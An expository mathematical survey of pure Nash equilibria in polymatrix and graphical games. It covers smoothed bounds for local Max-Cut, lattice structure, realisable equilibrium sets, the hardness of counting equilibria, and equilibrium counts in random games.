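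With more neighbours, there are too many choices of signs. Etscheid and Röglin instead looked at long sequences, and at pairs of consecutive switches by the same player. If a neighbour moves an even number of times between the two switches, or not at all, the weight of that link is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The combined gain therefore depends only on the neighbours who move an odd number of times in between. This gave the first quasi-polynomial bound for all graphs, such as n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. Chen, Guo and colleagues improved the bound in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019).

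If the noise affects every pair of players, including those with no link, the graph becomes complete. Angel, Bubeck and colleagues (2016) proved the first polynomial bound for this case, and Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran lowered it in *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018).

*Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (Schwartzman, 2024) extended the polynomial bounds to graphs with low arboricity, which is the smallest number of forests that the links can be divided into. A star has arboricity 1 even though its centre is linked to every other player. The proof arranges the players in layers so that each has few neighbours in the same or later layers, and considers pairs of switches between which no neighbour in an earlier layer moves.

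| Interaction graph | Bound on the number of steps, up to constant factors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any graph | φn^O(log n) | Etscheid and Röglin |
| Any graph | φn^O(√log n) | Chen and colleagues (2019) |
| Complete graph | φ⁵n^15.1 | Angel and colleagues |
| Complete graph | φn^7.83 | Bibak and colleagues |
| At most Δ neighbours | φ2^Δ nm² | Giannakopoulos and colleagues |
| Arboricity at most (log n)^(1−δ), for a fixed δ > 0 | φ times a polynomial in n | Schwartzman |

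Schwartzman calls proving a polynomial bound for all graphs a major open problem. A proof would have to rely on players moving one at a time. Michel and Scott show that if up to three players can change sides together whenever this raises the weight of the cut, the process can take 2^Ω(√n) steps even with noise. In *Smoothed Complexity of SWAP in Local Graph Partitioning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove a quasi-polynomial bound for two players at a time.

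*Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2018) extended the analysis to games with k actions in which both players on a link get equal payoffs and noise affects every payoff. For fixed k, the number of improving switches is polynomial on complete graphs and quasi-polynomial on other graphs. Giannakopoulos and colleagues added a bound of order k^(4Δ+6)nm²φ. This bound is polynomial if Δ is fixed, even when k grows with the game, and also if k is fixed and Δ grows like log n.

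This bound covers the five-action line of Heimann and colleagues, so a little noise makes improvement polynomial there too. Their payoffs range from single digits to more than 100^n. When these are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, even slight noise outweighs the small differences that keep the players switching for so long.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Another way to avoid long sequences is to ignore small gains. If all weights in a cut game are between 0 and 1 and players switch only when they gain more than ε, they stop after fewer than m/ε switches. At the resulting profile, nobody can gain more than ε by switching.

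This guarantee is weak for a player whose links all have tiny weights, because that player may still be able to double their payoff. A ρ-approximate equilibrium is a stricter notion, in which no player can multiply their payoff by more than ρ by switching strategy. Letting players switch only for large relative gains does not obviously reach such an equilibrium quickly, because a large relative gain for a player with small weights may barely change the potential.

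In 2010, Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds 3-approximate equilibria of cut games. Caragiannis and Jiang (2022) lowered the factor to 2.7371 in *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming*. Their algorithm uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to look for groups of players who can all improve considerably by switching together. If the optimisation shows that a set of players has no such improvement, the algorithm can rely on this bound. Otherwise, it randomly rounds the solution to choose who switches.

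An approximate equilibrium is not necessarily close to an exact one. Lampis notes that there is no obvious general way to turn the first into the second.

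## Which sets of profiles can be the full set of pure equilibria?

If payoffs can take any form, any set of profiles can be the full set of pure equilibria. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, which covers the empty set. For a non-empty set, let each player's payoff be minus the smallest number of players who must switch actions to reach the set. Nobody can gain by deviating from a profile in the set, and from any profile outside it someone gains by moving one step closer. But these payoffs depend on everyone's actions at once. The pairwise payoffs of a polymatrix game restrict which profiles can be equilibria together, and the signs of the links restrict them further.

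### Positive links: the equilibria form a lattice

Suppose each player has two actions and no weight is negative. One profile lies above another if the two differ and everyone who plays + in the lower one also plays + in the upper one.

The two-step method from the section on signs finds an equilibrium of such a game. If everyone starts on −, the first step, in which players only switch from − to +, is enough and leads to the lowest equilibrium. To see why, take any equilibrium y and suppose that only players who play + in y have switched so far. If player i now gains by switching, the sum h_i + Σ W_ij x_j is positive. This sum is at least as large at y, so i plays + in y too. Therefore, only players who play + in y ever switch. Similarly, starting with everyone on + and letting players switch down leads to the highest equilibrium.

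For any two equilibria, one can start from the profile in which each player plays + if they play + in either equilibrium. No player on + wants to switch, and upward switches lead to the lowest equilibrium above both. Similarly, downward switches lead to the highest equilibrium below both. The equilibria therefore form a non-empty lattice, an ordered set in which every pair has such a lowest upper bound and highest lower bound, even if there are ties.

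The lowest equilibrium above two others may involve more players than the two combined. Let players 1 and 2 form one coordination pair and players 3 and 4 another, and let player 5 play + only if players 1 and 3 both do (W_51 = W_53 = 1 and h_5 = −1). The game has four equilibria:

- (−, −, −, −, −)
- (+, +, −, −, −)
- (−, −, +, +, −)
- (+, +, +, +, +)

Combining the second and third gives (+, +, +, +, −), which is not an equilibrium because player 5 would switch. The fourth is the lowest equilibrium above both.

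With more than two actions, the same result holds if each player's actions have an order and every link has increasing differences:

A_ij(a′, b′) − A_ij(a, b′) ≥ A_ij(a′, b) − A_ij(a, b) whenever a′ is above a and b′ is above b.

In other words, a higher action by j makes higher actions more attractive to i. With two actions, the left side minus the right side is 4W_ij, so the condition is W_ij ≥ 0. Because payoffs are sums over links, checking each link separately is enough. We can order each player's actions freely, so the result also covers balanced networks, where relabelling actions makes all links positive.

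Games with this property are supermodular. Topkis proved in 1979 that they have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and Zhou proved in 1994 that their equilibria form a complete lattice. *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games* (2024) extends these results and corrects some problems in Zhou's proof. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) explains how the two extreme equilibria follow from applying Tarski's fixed-point theorem to the maps that give each player's lowest and highest best response. With finitely many actions, one can find the lowest equilibrium by starting from everyone's lowest action and repeatedly moving players to their lowest best response.

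*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that the lowest and highest pure equilibria also bound all correlated equilibria, which include all mixed ones, and that a broad class of learning processes eventually stays within the same bounds. If these two equilibria coincide, the game therefore has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed.

### Negative links: no equilibrium lies above another

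Now suppose that no weight is positive and there are no ties. Then no equilibrium can lie above another. If an equilibrium y lay above an equilibrium x, some player i would play − in x and + in y, so i's sum would be negative at x and positive at y. But the only changes from x to y are switches from − to +, which cannot raise i's sum when no weight is positive.

Roy and Sabarwal (2007), in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, studied this for general games with strategic substitutes, where higher actions by others make a player prefer lower ones. If such a game has several equilibria, no two are comparable, so the equilibria form a complete lattice only if there is exactly one. Ties can break this rule. In the triangle of players who want to differ, without biases, (+, −, −) and (+, +, −) are both equilibria, and the second lies above the first.

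The order depends on how the actions are labelled. In the one-way ring of four players who each want to differ from the next, neither of the two equilibria lies above the other. Relabelling the actions of every second player makes all the links positive and puts one equilibrium above the other.

The same proof limits the length of a chain of equilibria, each above the last, in tie-free games with links of both signs. If equilibrium y lies above equilibrium x, every player who moved up has a positive link from another player who moved up. Following these links backwards closes a cycle of positive links. A player moves up at most once along the chain, so the cycles for different steps share no players, and a chain of ℓ + 1 equilibria needs ℓ separate cycles. Aracena and colleagues proved a similar result for all Boolean networks. Their result requires positive cycles, but the links in those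 cycles need not all be positive.

### Sets that pairwise payoffs rule out

For two players, every game is a polymatrix game, so all 16 sets of profiles are possible. With three players, some sets are impossible. Take the four profiles in which an even number of players choose +:

(−, −, −), (+, +, −), (+, −, +), (−, +, +).

Let d(x_2, x_3) be player 1's advantage from playing + over −. If all four profiles are equilibria, then d(−, −) and d(+, +) are at most 0, while d(+, −) and d(−, +) are at least 0. But, as in the first section, d is affine (a constant plus one contribution from each neighbour), so

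d(−, −) + d(+, +) = d(+, −) + d(−, +).

The left side is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0, so all four values must be 0 and player 1 is always indifferent. The same is true of the other two players, so all eight profiles are equilibria. Therefore, no polymatrix game has exactly the four even profiles as its equilibria.

By symmetry, the same argument applies to the four profiles with an odd number of players on +. For three players, a set is possible unless it contains all four even profiles or all four odd ones, but not all eight profiles. Checking each of the 22 types of sets, up to renaming players and actions, confirms this. The condition excludes 30 of the 256 sets and leaves 226.

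One of the excluded sets, consisting of the four even profiles and (+, +, +), is a lattice. It is the equilibrium set of a game in which a player loses one point for being the only one on + and otherwise gets 0. The game has increasing differences, but each player's payoff depends jointly on the other two players' choices. Pairwise payoffs allow fewer lattices than Boolean networks with only positive links, since Aracena and colleagues note that every non-empty lattice of profiles is the set of fixed points of some such network.

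### Zero-sum games with the same equilibria

In *The Polymatrix Gap Conjecture*, Naumov and Simonelli (2021) compare classes of games by the sets of pure equilibria they can have. They prove that every polymatrix game with at least three players has the same pure equilibria as some zero-sum game, where the players' payoffs add up to zero at every profile.

In their construction, outsiders pay for each link. Whatever two linked players receive from their game in total, the other n − 2 players share the cost equally. Player i's new payoff is

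u_i′ = u_i − 1/(n − 2) · Σ [A_jk(a_j, a_k) + A_kj(a_k, a_j)], summed over all pairs {j, k} that do not include i.

The payments add up to the total payoff from the links, so the new payoffs sum to zero. No player's action affects their own payments, so best responses stay the same.

A zero-sum game needs at least three players to have exactly the two equilibria of a coordination pair. If (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, so are (a, b′) and (a′, b). With a third player who gives one point to each of the other two whenever they match, a zero-sum game can have only the two coordination equilibria.

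The new game is generally not a polymatrix game, because i's payments depend jointly on the actions of two other players. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) shows that linear programming efficiently finds a mixed equilibrium of any zero-sum polymatrix game. The construction also preserves mixed equilibria, so if it always produced a polymatrix game, the same method would efficiently find a mixed equilibrium of every polymatrix game, which is a PPAD-hard problem.

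The converse of the theorem fails from four players on. Naumov and Simonelli give a zero-sum game with two actions per player:

- If exactly n − 2 players choose +, each player on − pays one point to each player on +.
- Otherwise, each player on + pays one point to each player on −.

Its n + 1 pure equilibria are the profile with everyone on − and the n profiles with exactly one player on −. When exactly one player is on −, a player on + loses one point, but switching to − would leave n − 2 players on +, and the player would then lose points to all of them.

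Suppose a polymatrix game has these n + 1 equilibria, and let d be player 1's advantage from playing + over −, as a function of the others' actions. Everyone playing − is an equilibrium, so d(all −) ≤ 0. For each other player j, the profile in which only j plays − is an equilibrium, so d(all + except j) ≥ 0. Because d is affine, adding up these n − 1 values gives

Σ d(all + except j) = (n − 2) · d(all +) + d(all −).

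The left side is at least 0 and d(all −) is at most 0, so d(all +) is at least 0. The same holds for every player, so no player gains by deviating from the profile in which everyone plays +. This profile is an equilibrium of the polymatrix game, but not of the zero-sum game.

Naumov and Simonelli's proof uses one more inequality, d(all +) ≤ 0, and ends with a factor of n − 3, so it works only for four or more players. Without that inequality, the argument also covers three players, where the n + 1 profiles are the four even ones.

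### Games built from larger pieces

Naumov and Simonelli also define k-polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is a sum of functions that each depend on the actions of k players, including that player. Ordinary polymatrix games have k = 2. In their example with k = 3, four players sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each face adds 0 to the payoff of each of its three players if an even number of them choose +, −100 if one does, and −1 if all three do. The pure equilibria are the profiles in which zero or three players choose +, and no game with k = 2 can have this as its full set of pure equilibria.

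They prove that (n − 1)-polymatrix games can have exactly the same sets of pure equilibria as zero-sum games. To make an (n − 1)-polymatrix game zero-sum, the outsiders' payoffs again offset each piece. The converse construction starts from a zero-sum game with at least one pure equilibrium and gives each player j a piece that depends only on the others' actions. This piece is minus the highest payoff j could get against those actions, minus a large penalty for every switch the others would need to reach an equilibrium. A player's new payoff is the sum of the other players' pieces. At an equilibrium it equals the original payoff, and at any other profile someone gains by moving closer to an equilibrium. For three players, zero-sum games and polymatrix games can therefore have the same sets of pure equilibria.

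Any game built from pieces of size k can also be built from larger pieces, so raising k never removes a possible equilibrium set. Naumov and Simonelli conjecture that for every n ≥ 4 and a suitable choice of action sets, each increase in k from 2 to n − 1 makes new sets possible. They left the conjecture open, but their theorems settle it for four players, where only k = 2 and k = 3 matter.

Extending the argument about d proves the conjecture for every n. Suppose each player has two actions, + and −, and let D(m) be a player's advantage from playing + instead of −, averaged over all profiles in which m of the others play +. In a k-polymatrix game, this advantage is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k − 1 other players, so D is a polynomial in m of degree at most k − 1. If all profiles with t players on + are equilibria, then D(t − 1) ≥ 0 because players on + cannot gain by switching,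 and D(t) ≤ 0 because players on − cannot either.

If equilibria are required at t = 0, 2, …, k − 2 and n − 1 for even k, or at t = 1, 3, …, k − 2 and n − 1 for odd k, then the required sign of D alternates over the k + 1 values m = 0, 1, …, k − 2, n − 2 and n − 1. A polynomial of degree at most k − 1 can satisfy this only if it is zero everywhere. Then D(n − 1) = 0, so everyone playing + is also an equilibrium. In a (k + 1)-polymatrix game, D can have degree k and change sign k times, so it can produce exactly the required equilibria. With five players, for example, the profiles with one or four players on + can be the full equilibrium set if k = 4, but not if k = 3.

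### How many sets are possible?

When each player has two actions, the equilibrium set is the intersection of n sets, one for each player. Each player's set contains the profiles in which that player's action is a best response, and it corresponds to a threshold function of n variables. There are at most 2^(n²) such functions, so there are at most 2^(n³) equilibrium sets. This bound follows from counts collected by Honorio and Ortiz (2012) in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*. They also found the exact number for four players.

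| Players | Sets of profiles | Possible equilibrium sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 226 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 23,706 |
| 10 | 2^1,024 | at most 2^1,000 |
| 20 | 2^1,048,576 | at most 2^8,000 |

The exponent does grow like n³. Suppose half the players are always indifferent, and each of the others has a unique best response given by a threshold function of the indifferent players' choices. The equilibrium set then determines all of these threshold functions, so different functions give different sets. There are at least 2^(0.33m²) threshold functions of m variables. With m = n/2, this gives more than 2^(0.04n³) equilibrium sets.

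This contradicts a smaller bound in Honorio (2016), *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games*. Honorio gives an upper bound of order e^(n² log n) on the number of equilibrium sets, for any fixed number of actions and no limit on neighbours. The proof uses the VC dimension, a measure of how varied a family of sets is. A family with VC dimension D can contain about N^D sets, where N is the number of profiles, but the proof uses a count of only about m^D, where m is the number of actions. Since N = m^n, the exponent is missing a factor of n.

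If each player has at most k neighbours, far fewer sets are possible. With two actions, there are at most n^k ways to choose a player's neighbours and at most 2^((k+1)²) threshold functions for each choice, so for fixed k the exponent in the bound on the number of sets grows only like n log n.

### Recovering a game from its equilibria

Researchers who study voting can observe how people vote, but not their payoffs. Even the full set of equilibria does not reveal who influences whom. Honorio and Ortiz give three games without biases whose only equilibria are (+, +, +) and (−, −, −). In the first, player 1 influences player 2, who influences player 3; in the second, player 1 influences both others directly; in the third, all three influence one another. So at best one can recover the equilibrium set and some game that produces it. *From Sets of Equilibria to Structures of Interaction* examines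 how much more one can infer when all influence is known to be positive.

Honorio and Ortiz assume that each observation is a random equilibrium with probability q and a random non-equilibrium profile otherwise. Maximising the likelihood therefore favours games whose equilibria include many of the observations and few other profiles. If all weights and biases are zero, every profile is an equilibrium, so the game does not distinguish the observations from other profiles.

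The number of observations needed for a good fit depends on the logarithm of the number of possible equilibrium sets. This logarithm is proportional to 2^n for arbitrary games but at most proportional to n³ for two-action polymatrix games, so polynomially many observations are enough for the latter. Computing the best fit is harder. Checking whether a given set is the exact equilibrium set of some two-action polymatrix game requires finding weights that give at least one player a reason to switch at every profile outside the set, without knowing which player. Honorio and Ortiz state that this problem is NP-hard.

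A faster method estimates each player's payoffs separately, using logistic regression to predict the player's action from everyone else's, with a penalty that favours few neighbours. When each player has two actions and is influenced by at most k others, *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* proves that on the order of k² log n observations are enough to recover the equilibrium set, and that any method needs at least on the order of k log n. These bounds treat some quantities that depend on the distribution of the data as constants. The k² log n bound also requires every equilibrium to be strict, because an arbitrarily small error in the estimates can remove an equilibrium in which some player has another equally good action.

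*Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) extends the method to m actions. On the order of m⁴k⁴ log(nk) observations are enough to estimate each payoff to within ε/2, and any method needs at least on the order of k log(nm) to recover the equilibria. At every equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain more than ε by switching in the true game. The estimated and true games have the same equilibria if, in the true game, every switch away from an equilibrium lowers the switching player's payoff by more than ε and at every other profile some player can gain more than ε by switching. The error ε does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data, because the logistic model generally differs from the process that produced the observations.

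Ghoshal and Honorio applied the method to US Supreme Court rulings. The equilibria of the estimated game are the unanimous votes and the votes in which a united liberal bloc opposes a united conservative bloc. Two separate coordination pairs have the same pattern of four equilibria, which form a lattice.

### Pure equilibria among the mixed ones

The set of mixed equilibria of a polymatrix game is a finite union of polytopes, which are bounded regions defined by linear inequalities, such as points, line segments and polygons. Naumov and Simonelli credit Quintas (1989) with characterising this set.

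The set of mixed equilibria is a finite union of polytopes because payoffs are pairwise. A player's expected payoff from an action is a sum of terms, each linear in one neighbour's probabilities. If we fix a set of actions for each player, the conditions that all of these actions are best responses and that no others have positive probability are therefore linear, so the mixed profiles that satisfy them form a polytope, which may be empty. There are finitely many ways to choose the sets, and every equilibrium lies in at least one of these polytopes. In general games with three or more players, expected payoffs involve products of different players' probabilities, so the set of equilibria can be curved.

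A pure equilibrium is a corner of any of these polytopes that contains it, because all its probabilities are 0 or 1. In the three-player example from the first section, with h_3 = 1, the mixed equilibria form a point and a line segment. The point is the strict equilibrium (+, −, +). On the segment, player 1 plays −, player 2 plays +, and player 3, who is indifferent, plays + with any probability from 0 to 1/4. At probability 0, this is the pure equilibrium (−, +, −). If the probability were above 1/4, player 1 would switch to +.

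If a polymatrix game is also zero-sum, its mixed equilibria form a single polytope. At any mixed profile, the sum of the highest payoffs each player could get against the others' strategies is at least the sum of the actual payoffs, which is 0, and it equals 0 exactly at the equilibria. Since each of these highest payoffs is a maximum of linear functions, requiring their sum to be at most 0 defines a polytope. A strict equilibrium of such a game must therefore be its only equilibrium. If there were another, every point on the line segment between the two would also be an equilibrium, but at points close enough to the strict one, some player would be using a strictly worse action with positive probability.

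## How many pure equilibria can a game have?

In an n-player game with two actions per player and no ties, any two pure equilibria differ in the actions of at least two players. If they differed only in player i's action, each of i's two actions would be the only best response to the same choices by the others, which is impossible. Each combination of actions by the first n − 1 players is therefore part of at most one equilibrium, so the game has at most 2^(n−1) pure equilibria.

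With arbitrary payoffs, some games reach this cap. If every player gets a point whenever an even number of players choose +, all 2^(n−1) such profiles are strict equilibria. With three or more players, pairwise payoffs cannot produce this set, so the maximum for polymatrix games must be lower.

### The exact maximum for two actions

The previous section showed that if no weight is positive and there are no ties, no equilibrium lies above another. The number of equilibria is therefore at most the middle binomial coefficient, C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), by Sperner's theorem.

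A game can reach this number if every player is linked to every other and wants to differ from them. If n is even and there are no biases, the equilibria are exactly the profiles with n/2 players on each action. A player on + then faces n/2 − 1 others on + and n/2 on −, and would lose by switching. With four players, there are six such equilibria, compared with a maximum of eight for arbitrary payoffs. If n is odd, giving every player a small bias towards + removes the ties, and the equilibria are the profiles with (n + 1)/2 players on +.

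A game with symmetric weights and n players has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) strict equilibria, even if it mixes positive and negative links. Its strict equilibria are the strict local maxima of its potential, which is a quadratic function of n two-valued variables. *Local Maxima of Quadratic Boolean Functions* (Spink, 2013) proves Ron Holzman's conjecture that such a function has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) strict local maxima.

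The bound also holds when weights are asymmetric or one-way, because the combinatorial theorem behind Spink's proof does not require symmetry. For each player i, relabel the actions of everyone who has a positive link to i, so that all links into i become negative. If i plays + in one equilibrium and − in another, the others cannot all be at least as high in the first as in the second. Each player may need a different relabelling, so Sperner's theorem does not apply directly. Spink instead divides the 2^n profiles into C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) groups so that any two profiles in a group violate this condition for some player, which means each group contains at most one strict equilibrium.

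The table compares this maximum with the cap for arbitrary payoffs and with networks in which everyone wants to match everyone else equally strongly.

| Players | Any payoffs | Polymatrix games | Everyone linked and wanting to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 512 | 252 | 6 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 184,756 | 11 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 155,117,520 | 16 |

The last column follows from the thresholds of Vanelli and colleagues. If k matchers play + in an equilibrium, they must be the k with the lowest thresholds, so each k from 0 to n allows at most one equilibrium, and there are at most n + 1 in total. The thresholds 0, 1, …, n − 1 give exactly that many, with ties. Any two strict equilibria must differ in the actions of at least two players, so there are at most ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 strict equilibria.

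When all the players are differers and are all linked, the number of equilibria depends on how many of them can choose either action. Suppose k players choose + in an equilibrium. If the thresholds force a players to choose + and let b others choose either action, then C(b, k − a) equilibria have exactly k players choosing +. Vanelli and colleagues show that k can take at most two values, which must be consecutive. Ten differers without biases have 252 equilibria, but if two always choose + and two always choose −, only C(6, 3) = 20 remain.

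Positive links allow many more equilibria when the weights are unequal. If n players form separate coordination pairs, the game has 2^(n/2) pure equilibria, and joining all the pairs with weak positive links does not change this number.

The maximum can also be lower when the shortest positive cycle is long. Any two equilibria differ in the strategies of at least as many players as that cycle contains, so Richard bounds the number of equilibria by the size of the largest error-correcting code with that minimum distance. If no two players influence each other with links of the same sign, the distance is at least three. No profile is then within one player's switch of two different equilibria, so a game with n players has at most 2^n/(n + 1) equilibria. For 20 players, the limit is 49,932.

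If each player has m > 2 actions, a tie-free game has at most m^(n−1) pure equilibria, by the same argument as before. Spink's theorem does not cover this case. If every two players are linked and want to choose different actions, and m divides n, the equilibria are the profiles with n/m players on each action. With six players and three actions, there are 90 such equilibria, compared with the upper bound of 243 for tie-free games.

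Ties allow more equilibria, up to all 2^n profiles when every player is always indifferent. If even one player is not always indifferent, at most three quarters of the profiles can be equilibria. Changing the action of a neighbour with a nonzero weight changes the advantage of one of that player's actions over the other, so the player has a strict preference for at least half of the others' joint choices. Each strict preference rules out one profile. The triangle of players who want to differ reaches this limit, with six equilibria out of eight profiles.

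### Counting them is hard even when finding one is easy

The earlier reduction from 3-SAT preserves the number of solutions, so counting equilibria is #P-complete. But even deciding whether those games have an equilibrium is hard. Dyer and Mohanaraj showed that counting remains #P-complete for two-action games in which finding an equilibrium is easy.

Suppose no player has more than four neighbours. A player on + gets 1 for each neighbour on −, and a player on − gets 4 for each neighbour on +. If none of a player's neighbours plays +, then + is better. If at least one does, − is better, because it gives at least 4 and + gives at most 3. So in an equilibrium no two neighbours both play +, and everyone on − has a neighbour on +. The players on + therefore form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two of them are neighbours and every other player is a neighbour of at least one of them.

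Every maximal independent set of the graph gives exactly one equilibrium, in which the players in the set play + and the others do not. A line of four players has three of these sets: {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. A single pass through the players finds one, by putting each player on + unless a neighbour already plays it. Counting the sets is #P-complete, so counting the equilibria is too.

In *Approximately Counting Locally-Optimal Structures*, Goldberg, Gysel and Lapinskas (2014) note that counting maximal independent sets is #P-complete even on bipartite graphs. Relabelling the actions on one side of a bipartite graph turns all of this game's negative links positive. Counting equilibria is therefore hard even when every link is positive, although the equilibria then form a lattice whose lowest and highest members are easy to find.

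In the bipartite case, the number of equilibria is also the number of different unions that can be formed from the neighbour sets of the players on the left. The players on the right who must play − are exactly those in the union of the neighbour sets of the left players who play +. For example, if three players on the left have the neighbour sets {1}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, there are six different unions, including the empty one, and so six equilibria.

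### Estimating the number is hard too

Dyer and Mohanaraj proved that no polynomial-time approximation scheme can count the equilibria of these games unless NP = RP, even if players have at most seven neighbours. An approximation scheme estimates a number to within any chosen relative error. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions that fast randomised algorithms can answer without ever giving a false "yes", and most researchers believe it is smaller than NP.

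A simple construction shows why estimates are hard when players can have many neighbours. Start from a graph with n vertices, and replace each vertex with K separate pairs of linked players. If two vertices were linked, link every player in one group to every player in the other. To choose a maximal independent set in the new graph, one first chooses a maximal independent set S in the old graph and then one player from each pair at the vertices of S. The new graph therefore has

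Σ 2^(K|S|)

maximal independent sets, where the sum is over all maximal independent sets S of the old one. If the largest independent set has size α, this total lies between 2^(Kα) and 2^(Kα+n). With K = n + 3, even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two reveals α, and finding α is NP-hard.

Goldberg and colleagues found that counting local optima can be harder than counting global ones. On bipartite graphs, estimating the number of maximal independent sets is as hard as estimating the number of satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Estimating the number of largest independent sets is equivalent to a problem that most researchers think is easier but still not solvable in polynomial time. With suitable biases, the largest independent sets are exactly the equilibria that maximise the potential. Estimating the number of these equilibria therefore appears easier than estimating the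 number of all equilibria.

### Random weights: one equilibrium on average

Suppose all weights are independent, each is as likely to be w as −w, and ties have probability zero. The average number of pure equilibria is then exactly 1, whatever the graph and the biases:

- Changing another player's action only flips the sign of a weight in i's sum, so the probability p_i that i prefers + is the same whatever the others do.
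- Different players' preferences depend on different weights, so each profile is an equilibrium with a probability that is a product of factors p_i or 1 − p_i. Over all profiles, these products add up to Π(p_i + 1 − p_i) = 1.

If player i has a tie with probability α_i, the average number of equilibria is Π(1 + α_i). When every player has at least one nonzero incoming weight, each α_i is at most 1/2, so the average is at most 1.5^n. A ring with random weights of 1 and −1 and no biases reaches this bound, with an average of about 3,325 equilibria for 20 players. The bound is a fraction (3/4)^n of the 2^n profiles. Honorio and Ortiz likewise showed that in random linear influence games the share of profiles that are equilibria is exponentially small with high probability.

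Even when the average number of equilibria is 1, a typical game may have none. Consider a line of players with no biases and independent weights from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. Each player in the middle responds only to the stronger of the two incoming links, and each player at the end has only one. Following these links from any player leads to two neighbours who respond to each other. If the links between them have opposite signs, they play matching pennies, and the game has no equilibrium. If M pairs of neighbours respond to each other, an equilibrium exists with probability 2^(−M), and when one exists, there are 2^M.

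Averaging over M gives an existence probability of 50% for two players, 17% for ten and 0.03% (about one game in 3,300) for fifty. Fifty-player games that have at least one equilibrium have about 3,300 on average.

### Mutual weights: exponentially many

The average number of equilibria changes greatly if the two weights on each link are equal rather than independent. With two players and no biases, equal weights always give two equilibria, while independent weights give two if their signs agree and none otherwise.

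The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a standard model of disordered magnets called spin glasses, extends the case of mutual weights to n players. Each pair of players shares one weight, drawn from a normal distribution. In 1980, Tanaka and Edwards, and separately Bray and Moore, calculated that the average number of local optima grows like e^(0.199n), using methods from statistical physics that were not fully rigorous. Addario-Berry, Lugosi and colleagues proved this growth rate in *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2017). The average grows by about 22% with each additional player, reaching just under 60 for 20 players and about 470 million for 100.

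The proof considers how much each player would lose by switching from a fixed profile x. Up to a factor of two, player i's loss is Z_i = x_i Σ W_ij x_j. The weight between i and j contributes the same amount to Z_i and Z_j, so if it favours i's action it also favours j's. The losses are therefore positively correlated, and all of them are positive more often than if they were independent. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that this multiplies the probability 2^(−n) by

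√((n − 2)/(2n − 2)) · E exp(L²/(4(n − 1))),

where L is the sum of the absolute values of n independent standard normal variables. Since L² averages about 2n²/π, the growth rate is at least 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Unusually large values of L raise it to 0.199.

The same calculation works when the weights W_ij and W_ji have correlation η. For positive η, the average number of equilibria grows exponentially, at a rate of at least η/(π(1 + η)). For negative η it shrinks exponentially, so large games almost never have an equilibrium. When the weights are independent (η = 0), the average number of equilibria is 1.

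Most equilibria of the spin glass have a potential well below the maximum. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove that a typical equilibrium has a potential of about 0.506n^1.5, while the maximum is about 0.763n^1.5. They point out that players who keep making improving switches may not reach a typical equilibrium.

With arbitrary payoffs, shared interests have a similar effect. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) studies games in which the two players' payoffs at each profile are equal with probability p and independent otherwise. If each player has K actions, the average number of equilibria is 1 − p + pK²/(2K − 1), which is about 5.9 when K = 100 and p = 0.1.

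Pairwise payoffs reduce the number of local optima because the potential changes only gradually from one profile to the next. If the potential instead had an independent random value at every profile, each profile would have a higher value than all n of its neighbours with probability 1/(n + 1). A 20-player game would then have about 50,000 equilibria on average, compared with fewer than 60 in the spin glass.

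### Random payoff tables: how connectivity matters

Most research on random games gives each player a full table of independent random payoffs. With two actions and no ties, the average number of equilibria is again 1 on every graph. When every player is linked to every other, the distribution of this number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as n grows, a result reviewed in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025). For large n, at least one equilibrium therefore exists with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

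Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal (2007), in *The Impact of Network Topology on Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, calculated how this probability depends on the graph.

| Network | Probability of an equilibrium as n grows |
|---|---|
| Line | 0 |
| Trees whose longest path keeps growing | 0 |
| Star | 0.75 |
| Two centres, each linked to all other players | 0.68 |
| Complete bipartite graph | 0.63 |
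| Everyone linked | 0.63 |

In a star, each of the centre's two actions determines the outer players' best responses. In a large star the two sets of responses almost certainly differ, so they correspond to different entries in the centre's table. Each action is the centre's best response at its entry with probability 1/2, so at least one gives an equilibrium with probability 3/4. With m centres, each of the 2^m joint actions gives an equilibrium with probability 2^(−m), so at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − 2^(−m))^(2^m), which approaches 1 − 1/e as m grows.

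The probability falls more slowly on trees with more branching. For 50 players, Dilkina and colleagues found that it was about 0.04 on a line and 0.25 on a tree with a branching factor of five. Randomly rewiring a few links of a regular network also raised the probability sharply.

Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2014), in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*, studied random graphs in which each pair of players is linked with the same probability. As the average number of links per player grows, equilibria first disappear and then return:

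- If there are almost no links in the whole graph, an equilibrium almost certainly exists.
- If there are many links in total but each player has fewer than about 0.5 log n on average, an equilibrium almost certainly does not exist.
- If players have more than about 2 log n links on average, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

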